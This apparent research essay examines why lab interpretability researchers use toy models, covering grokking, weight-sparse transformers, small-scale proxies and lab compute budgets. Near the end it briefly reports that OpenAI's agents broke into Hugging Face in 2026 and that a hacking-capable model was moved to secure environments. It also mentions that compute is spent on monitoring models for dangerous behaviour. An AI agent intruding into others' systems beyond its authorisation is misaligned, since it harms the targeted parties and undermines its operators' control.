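The researchers kept some templates for each person out of training, so the network could not pass the test by repeating a memorised sentence. They also knew the lowest average loss a network could reach without learning anything about individuals. It could only predict from how common each city or employer was, so that loss equalled the entropy of those frequencies. Any lower loss meant that the network had learned something about particular people.

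The network quickly learned the overall frequencies, then made no visible progress for a long time, and finally began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

To find out what happened during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a network at different stages and trained new networks from scratch, each using the attention patterns of one copy. Patterns from after the plateau eliminated it, so the original network had evidently learned where to direct its attention during that period. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they directed attention to the type of fact and away from the person's name.

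The network left the plateau sooner when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, but it then learned more slowly about the people who appeared rarely. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later combined the advantages of uneven and even data, and left the final network with more knowledge.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained finished networks on facts about new people. Within a few hundred steps, the networks lost much of what they had learned about the original population while learning little about the new one. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers suspected that the new facts were overwriting old ones in the MLPs. They tested this with a smaller model, a single MLP without attention, and it reproduced the main results. The smaller model was useful because it ruled out attention as a necessary cause. Saving compute is unlikely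 to have been the reason for using it, since they had already trained the larger network.

Compute did affect how the study measured knowledge. Researchers usually measure a model's knowledge by asking it questions, but these networks would have needed extra training at every stage before they could answer any. Zucchet and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute, so they arranged the biographies so that they could measure the network's knowledge directly from its predictions.

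### What it costs when every data point is a training run

A toy network costs almost nothing to train once, but a large set of runs can add up. The 200 semi-grokking runs used 1,775 sums on average, each with four input tokens, and at least one run lasted 32 million passes. If they all lasted that long, the total was about

200 × 32 million × 1,775 × 4 × 6 × 200,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is about a fifth of the compute used to train Pythia-160M. The table compares it with larger versions, again assuming the chips run at full speed and the models fit in memory.

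| 200 training runs | Total compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-grokking, 200,000 parameters | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| Semi-grokking, 1 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7 years |
| Pythia-1B on its usual text | 3.8 × 10²³ | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 108,000 years |

A typical university group could not run the experiment at a billion parameters, but a large lab could. A thousandth of Anthropic's estimated computing power, running at a third of full speed, could train Pythia-1B 200 times in about two and a half weeks. A lab researcher would have to decide whether one experiment justifies that share of the company's chips. At GPT-4's scale, 200 runs would take more than eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so even the richest lab would have to run far fewer.

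Unusually long training makes the problem worse. Singh and colleagues had to train 100 times as long as in the earlier study to see in-context learning disappear. If Pythia-1B needed 100 times its usual training to show the same effect, one run would take about five years on four A100s.

Free compute would therefore remove one reason for keeping these networks small, since researchers could repeat the training of much larger ones. It would not shorten each run in proportion to the number of chips, because each training step has to wait for the one before. At a thousandth of a second per step, 32 million steps take nine hours on any number of chips. Researchers would also still lack a formula for the generalising circuit in a language model, and they still could not remove the burstiness from English text without the text ceasing to be English.

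### Does grokking happen in language models?

Grokking may depend on conditions that developers of language models rarely create. In OpenAI's experiments, it was typical when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on training and unseen equations tended to rise together. The best-known run went through its 4,656 training equations about 110,000 times, whereas a language model is usually trained on most of its text about once.

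Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden change requires one group of circuits that memorise and another that generalise, with nothing in between. But language involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, so they expect the circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Many small transitions at different times could then add up to smooth improvement.

*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking outside arithmetic, on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. The effect was weaker, and according to Varma and colleagues, it required an unusual set-up in which the networks started with very large parameters. These results show that grokking doesn't depend on algorithmic data, but the experiments still used artificial conditions.

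The conditions could become less artificial if developers run short of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this possible shortage makes grokking important, because longer training might improve generalisation without more data. The argument is a reason to look for grokking in language models, but doesn't show that it occurs there.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct claim that grokking occurs when large language models are pretrained. They examined ten snapshots from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters. When they matched groups of training passages with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions often rose long after the loss on the passages had levelled off. They call this local grokking. They found no single moment at which the model as a whole changed from memorising to generalising.

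This evidence is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's accuracy had to jump at about that point whatever the cause. They also counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, which can happen before the model has seen the passage. They acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

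Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues gave each snapshot extra training before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. They also had no separate validation set of the kind used in the original experiments.

Muckatira and colleagues trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether the models gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. For each pair, they checked whether the crucial phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In five areas of grammar, the models generally reached 80% accuracy earlier on phrases that had appeared than on phrases that had not.

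Both groups reached 80% between steps 100 and 2,000, so the delay was at most twentyfold, compared with roughly a thousandfold in OpenAI's example. The researchers also dropped a sixth area of grammar from the main analysis because it showed no delay, so the study can't show how common such delays are. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text probably also contain more common words, which might make them easier to learn. The comparison with random divisions of the test sentences rules out chance, but not this explanation.

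A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. There is more support for the broader pattern that a network's internal mechanisms can change before its performance does. The review cites the attention circuits that formed during the plateau Zucchet and colleagues observed. It also cites a language model that learned to fill in missing words, where attention patterns that tracked sentence structure appeared before the model's score on a grammar test improved.

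## Small models forced by a lab's own budget

Researchers at rich labs also use small models when they would prefer larger ones. The clearest example in interpretability is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). It describes language models trained so that almost every weight is zero, which lets a person trace some of their circuits one connection at a time. The researchers would like to do this with a model as capable as GPT-3, but their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

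### Training with almost no connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every number, or channel, in the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. This makes training less likely to spread one concept across many channels. In the sparsest models Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

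After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of weights it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the software still calculates how every weight should change. The software applies a milder rule to activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

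One part of the model stays dense, a table of scores for every pair of tokens, much like the one that makes up the zero-layer transformer in Anthropic's 2021 paper. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to.

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other OpenAI models. Ten billion of those tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive because the researchers hoped this would make interesting circuits visible in a small model.

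### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. In one, it must close a string with the right quotation mark, single or double. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They described a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They gave every node an on/off switch and adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation), so the node carries no information about the particular input.

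Gao and colleagues usually required each circuit to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in the circuit, the model became much worse at the task.

Making the weights sparser without changing the size of the matrices gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger matrices with the same number of nonzero weights gave simpler circuits and better predictions, but they take more compute even when the extra entries are all zeros.

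### How the model closes a string

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple. Each circuit took one researcher about a day.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position to determine which positions to copy from, and the information it copies is called a "value".

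In the string circuit, the first MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is nearly constant, so the head always attends to a quotation mark, copies its type and makes the matching mark more likely.

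The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could therefore find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the simplified description of the circuit leaves out other components with another 1,217 edges.

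### A weakness shared with dense models

The bracket circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in an early layer averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it falls as the number of tokens grows. Suppose the later head needs an average above 0.07 to treat a list as nested. After 20 tokens, one open bracket gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the circuit answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the circuit mistakes a nested list for a flat one.

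Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model, which closed long nested lists incorrectly. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also closed the long lists incorrectly.

The error that sparse and dense models share on long lists is the paper's best evidence that a finding from a sparse model transfers to dense ones. It doesn't prove that the models share a circuit, since a dense model might fail on long lists for another reason. But the researchers found the weakness by reading a sparse circuit, and it would have been hard to find in a dense model's weights. Gao and colleagues also report that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different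 random starting points. That overlap in predictions is only weak evidence that the models work in similar ways.

A more direct approach is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. The researchers connected the two with "bridges", small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention layer and each MLP. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards good predictions when the computation begins in one model and finishes in the other.

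In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, translated the change across a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

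### What GPT-3's level would cost

Sparse models are expensive because GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The fastest circuits on an H100 are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, but they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. The slower circuits can, and Gao and colleagues found that these finished the work faster when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Their training method couldn't use this speedup, partly because it still calculates an update for every weight. They could have tried to redesign it, but chose to keep their code easy to change. They don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, even on specially designed chips.

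GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A sparse model of the same ability would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.5 to 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and at most about 60% of its estimate for Grok 4. The run would cost $30 million to $310 million at the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. It would take roughly 3 to 30 months on a hundredth of OpenAI's estimated computing power, running at a third of full speed.

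The estimate is crude because Gao and colleagues measured the multiplier on small models, and it could change with size. Since 2020, better training methods have also reduced the compute needed to reach GPT-3's level. But the order of magnitude suggests that OpenAI could train one such model if its managers thought it important enough. Matching GPT-4 in the same way would take 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4 to 40 times the estimate for Grok 4. The researchers therefore rule out using the method to train a frontier model or to interpret one fully.

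Running a sparse model, like training one, takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and the search for circuits runs the model many times. To tune that search, Gao and colleagues made 256 attempts for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 for a model tested on all 20 tasks.

### Which limit comes first

Besides compute, there is another obstacle to a GPT-3-level model. Gao and colleagues report difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The models in their main comparison of sizes had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million, according to their chart. If a sparse model needed nonzero parameters equal to only 1% of GPT-3's parameter count, it would still need 1.75 billion.

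The published models were cheap by OpenAI's standards. With the usual GPT-2 proportions, a model with eight layers and 2,048 channels has about 400 million weights, counting the zeros. One pass through 35 billion tokens would take

6 × 400 million × 35 billion ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which is less than a third of the compute used to train Pythia-160M. Four A100s could do it in under a day at full speed, and a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power could do it in about four minutes at a third of full speed. Real runs would be slower because the software spends a lot of time picking out the largest weights, and the project involved many runs. Even so, OpenAI could have trained a model 100 times as expensive without much trouble.

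The loss of interpretability therefore seems to be the first limit on the way to GPT-3. Training on more tokens would not solve it, because in these experiments that improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues found that in the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, since sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, while these models have thousands of channels. An eight-layer transformer with a million channels would have about 100 trillion weights, nearly all of them zero. Training it on the same 35 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4. A lack of compute may therefore keep the researchers from testing one of their own proposals for keeping larger models interpretable.

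The team chose small models at least partly because compute is limited. If compute were free, they would train wider and more capable models, as their plan to reach GPT-3's level shows. Free compute would only make sparse weights more attractive, so a limited budget doesn't explain that choice. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls having to train a new model "a downside of our approach" that they tolerate because the circuits are so clean.

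These motives fit Galilean idealization, but the researchers might find they can't remove the simplification. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, neither more compute nor better methods would make a fully interpretable GPT-3 possible.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

Switching off most of a network changes the conditions in which the rest operates. A search that tries many combinations of nodes might therefore find a small circuit that does the task well but works differently from the full model.

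In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, work done as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and largely reproduced OpenAI's main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

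Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found circuits of about 30 nodes that were right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a faithful method shouldn't find a compact circuit for a task the model never learned.

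Other circuits did real tasks in the wrong way. In one, an attention head that normally attended to the name in the sentence attended equally to every token instead. The circuit still worked because it had kept only nodes that responded to names.

The most serious failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had opposite genders in every example that Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The complete model was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of these produced circuits that used the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender names.

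Drori criticizes the search method, not sparse training. The criticism may not fully apply to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori came to think that averages might have given more faithful ones, which would have needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. In a comment on the post, another researcher suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on. A circuit would pass only if it kept working whatever the adversary chose.

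Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's bracket circuit to predict errors that the full model then made, whereas many of Drori's circuits would have led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar sentences. Small size alone is poor evidence that a circuit is faithful, so the successful predictions are more informative than the 16-fold difference.

In another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Restoring the weight had to recover at least 75% of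 the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The rule also had to hold up on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The result supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that the rules can't express, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

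### Ways around the cost

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes avoiding the expense of training sparse models either by developing more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took the second route. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices,

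W ≈ AB.

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. When the researchers replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way and adjusted the remaining weights, they reached a loss of 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

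This would be a large saving if it held at the sparsity levels that made OpenAI's circuits readable, but only about 68% of the weights in the comparison model were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. Their work makes a moderately sparse description of a dense model much cheaper to obtain, but they have not shown that a person could read the whole description.

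Sparse training might also be less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers could trace some circuits in dense models without first training a replacement. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the compute requirements of weight-sparse training and the loss of interpretability in larger models as unsolved problems.

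Researchers already use sparse models to make circuits easier to compare. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for example, includes models at five levels of sparsity, partly because their circuits are smaller. Small sparse models are useful for such comparisons even if nobody ever builds large ones.

### Small models that stand in for large ones

Labs also save compute with small-scale proxies, which fail if the large model behaves differently. A toy model, though, can differ from production models on purpose and still succeed. For example, features in Anthropic's 2022 toy networks formed regular polygons, which may not occur in Claude, but the networks showed that training can produce superposition.

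OpenAI used proxies to predict the performance of GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers trained smaller models with the same method and fitted their losses to the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is training compute, c is a floor that more compute can't lower, and b is negative. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. After a 10,000-fold increase, 0.8⁴ or about 41% of it would remain. The smaller models took at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch AI's estimate is about as much as Pythia-1B. From these, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code.

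The same report describes a task, hindsight neglect, on which smaller models would have misled researchers who used them to predict GPT-4's performance. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value or by its outcome. Performance had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Proxies can also help developers choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. One important hyperparameter, the learning rate, controls how far the weights move at each step. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model may be wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings stay almost the same. With a common training algorithm, for instance, the learning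 rate for the inner matrices should be inversely proportional to width, so a network 16 times as wide needs one-sixteenth of the rate.

A method called muTransfer lets a developer try many settings on a small model and apply the best ones to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run.

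A Google DeepMind study looks more like toy-model research. Some large transformers become unstable during training when smaller ones with the same settings do not. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues explain that these failures had been hard to study because of the resources needed to reproduce them. They found that two of these instabilities also appear in small models if the learning rate is high enough. In one, the scores that determine where an attention head attends grow too large.

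Like the researchers who studied grokking, Wortsman and colleagues chose unusual conditions to make instabilities visible in a small network. But they also had to show that these were the same instabilities that occur in large models. Their main evidence was that remedies developed for large models, such as rescaling the queries and keys before an attention head compares them, worked equally well in the small ones. If the remedies had failed, the small models would have been poor proxies. Counting this study as toy-model research would overstate how often lab researchers prefer small networks, because this team turned to them when large ones proved too expensive.

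## How much compute, time and freedom to publish lab researchers have

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all train far larger models than the toy models their researchers write about. But the first premise of the argument from the labs' choice is about the compute those researchers could have used, which may be much less than their company has. Labs use their chips to serve customers and train products, and research teams compete for the rest. Researchers can run short of compute even at a company with a vast number of GPUs, as a former leader of a safety team at OpenAI says his team did.

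### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this effort, to be used over four years. It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so it was unclear how much of the 20% the team itself would get.

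Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less in the company's quarterly compute budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets.

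One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. A small allowance in the first year would have fit the last reading, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year.

After resigning, Leike wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. His posts confirm a shortage but don't give its size. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the problem became serious only after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Even so, these accounts are good evidence that OpenAI tightly rationed compute for one of its best-known safety teams. The team still published research,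 and according to one source the shortage mainly held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Where the labs' compute goes

Most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running trained models, mainly for customers. These figures are approximate because the reports relied on investor documents that projected the last quarter. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, spending was split roughly evenly between the two, although the R&D share still grew in dollar terms, to a projected $9 billion or so.

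In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million in 2024, or 10% of R&D compute spending. The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. A team that studies toy models shares this money with the people preparing the next flagship model.

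When one project gives up compute, others quickly take it. In August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra, a forthcoming model, into more secure computing environments because of its hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An interpretability researcher who asks for a thousand GPUs would probably be taking them from another project.

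Epoch AI estimates, again from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure for all uses at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For Google DeepMind, even the total amount of compute is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for December 2025 because it doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and the rest of its business.

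None of these estimates separates safety or interpretability research from other R&D, so they don't show how much compute an interpretability team at any of the three labs receives. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount. It does say that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This figure is separate from the 2023 pledge and doesn't measure compute given to researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI also pledged $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, but that money goes to people outside the company (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

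### What a small allowance can buy

Without knowing a team's allowance, we can still ask how small it would have to be before toy models were all that the team could afford. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour,

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For large training runs they assume 15–35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The table uses 25%, $2 and the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The FLOP figures are the rough estimates from earlier sections for Anthropic's one-layer transformer of 2026 (the "tiny transformer"), Google DeepMind's grokking experiments and Pythia-1B.

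| Work | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the tiny transformer | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.002 | under 1 cent |
| Test 7,765 of its virtual weights | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 51 | $100 |
| 200 semi-grokking runs | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | $120 |
| Train Pythia-1B | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $4,300 |
| Train Pythia-1B 200 times | 3.8 × 10²³ | 430,000 | $850,000 |
| Test every virtual weight in the tiny transformer that lacks an exact formula | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 million | $2.7 million |
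| Test every virtual weight in a model ten times as large | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 130 million | $270 million |

Small networks use GPUs inefficiently, so the lowest cost estimates in the table are too low. But even at 1% utilisation, training the tiny transformer would cost about ten cents.

Suppose the Superalignment team had received only 1% of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so 1% would be about 1,030, or 41 for each of 25 people. In one week, 41 H100s could train Pythia-1B three times, using about 3.6 million times the compute used to train the tiny transformer. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, that much compute could train a model with about 5.5 billion parameters, 1,900 times as many as the tiny transformer.

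Researchers could still use a larger model with a much smaller compute allowance. With one H100 for eight hours, a researcher could train a model with about 190 million parameters on six billion tokens. She could also download an open model instead of training one. The first premise therefore still holds under severe rationing for any study in which training a single network uses most of the compute. Anthropic's 2022 experiments on superposition are a clear example.

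OpenAI's researchers also spend far more than this on AI assistance. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, according to OpenAI measurements reported by The Next Web. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, enough to rent the GPUs to train Pythia-1B from scratch. These figures are based on OpenAI's customer prices, which may be well above its own costs, and researchers who are allowed to run agents aren't necessarily allowed to train models. Even so, with spending this high, it is hard to believe that OpenAI couldn't afford a few dollars for a larger network.

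The premise is much weaker when a study needs many runs or an exhaustive analysis. Our imaginary researcher would need 14 months on her 41 H100s to train Pythia-1B 200 times, and nearly four years to test the tiny transformer's virtual weights. Either job would take only weeks with the whole team's GPUs, but she would have to persuade her colleagues or managers that the result was worth it. Testing every weight in a model ten times as large would take the team about 15 years.

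Analysis can take more compute than training even when researchers don't test every weight. Turner and colleagues trained the transcoder for the tiny transformer's MLP on 1.64 billion sets of activations. By the usual rule, this took about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 12 times as much as training the transformer.

Some papers from the labs also involve universities, and readers can't tell from an affiliation whose chips the researchers used. The team from University College London and Google DeepMind that studied how in-context learning fades said that limited training resources had kept it from testing large language models. The premise that lab researchers have enough compute to work with large models therefore didn't hold for that study.

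Where the premise does hold, the reason for a small model may still not be scientific.

### Researchers' time

Small networks train quickly. The tiny transformer trained for 11,933 steps, which would take about two minutes at a hundredth of a second per step. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, lasted 90 to 165 days. A researcher who revises an experiment ten times a day needs runs closer to two minutes. Because training steps must run in sequence, even free compute would shorten her runs only up to a point.

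Lab researchers sometimes choose to save their own time rather than compute. For example, the OpenAI researchers who trained weight-sparse transformers chose code that was easy to change over code that might have run faster.

The order of a team's experiments could show how much speed matters in its choice of small networks. Researchers who use small networks mainly to save time should explore ideas on them and then repeat the important results on larger ones, since they can tolerate a single slow run. If repeating an experiment on a larger network would take only a day and the team still doesn't do it, the team probably has another reason for using small ones.

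Coding agents may provide a second test. The Next Web reports that agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than the human researchers before June 2026, but 3.1 times as many by mid-August. Toy models should now start to grow if the labour of running experiments had kept them small, but agents may make less difference if the obstacle was the time a person needs to understand the results. The test is imperfect because over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, and researchers may use agents to run more small experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

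### Secrecy and security

A lab may let its researchers study a production model but not publish what they find. Turner and colleagues could show that "utions" never follows "IN" in the tiny transformer's training data because they could search the text and discuss it openly. A similar claim about Claude would reveal something about training data that Anthropic keeps private.

Secrecy can explain why lab researchers avoid their employer's own models, but not why they choose toy models over open ones such as Pythia-6.9B, which contains no Anthropic or OpenAI secrets. Secrecy also isn't absolute, since Anthropic has published detailed studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If secrecy were the main cause, we would expect lab researchers to use large open models in their papers and their employer's models in private. The best evidence would come from comparing a lab's internal reports with its publications,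 or from finding studies it finished but did not release.

Former employees could describe how much compute they had, but they haven't always been free to speak. Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing its exit paperwork. At least before May 2024, then, a lack of complaints from former staff was poor evidence that they had been given enough compute.

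Security can also limit access to large models, whatever the budget. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. A month later, many projects that used Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, although safety and alignment work had priority. A toy transformer that adds numbers doesn't need these precautions. If such restrictions push researchers toward small networks, researchers should use them more soon after restrictions begin and less once the lab lifts them.

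### Ease of release and replication

Researchers may also choose a small model because they can release it publicly. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on English text and code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection. Their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of the one from Pleias-1.2B, a publicly available language model. Their appendix also mentions a "released" transcoder. With this data and tokenizer, Anthropic could share the model without revealing anything about Claude, and outsiders could train their own copy for almost nothing.

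All of this is consistent with a model designed for easy release, but Turner and colleagues give two other reasons for making it small, both about the analysis. Open materials would not have required such a small model, since Pleias-1.2B is also public and has about 400 times as many parameters.

If researchers choose toy models partly because they are easier to release, they would likely publish the models' parameters and code promptly, and use larger models when they don't plan to release anything. A team that never shares its toy models must have built them for some other reason.

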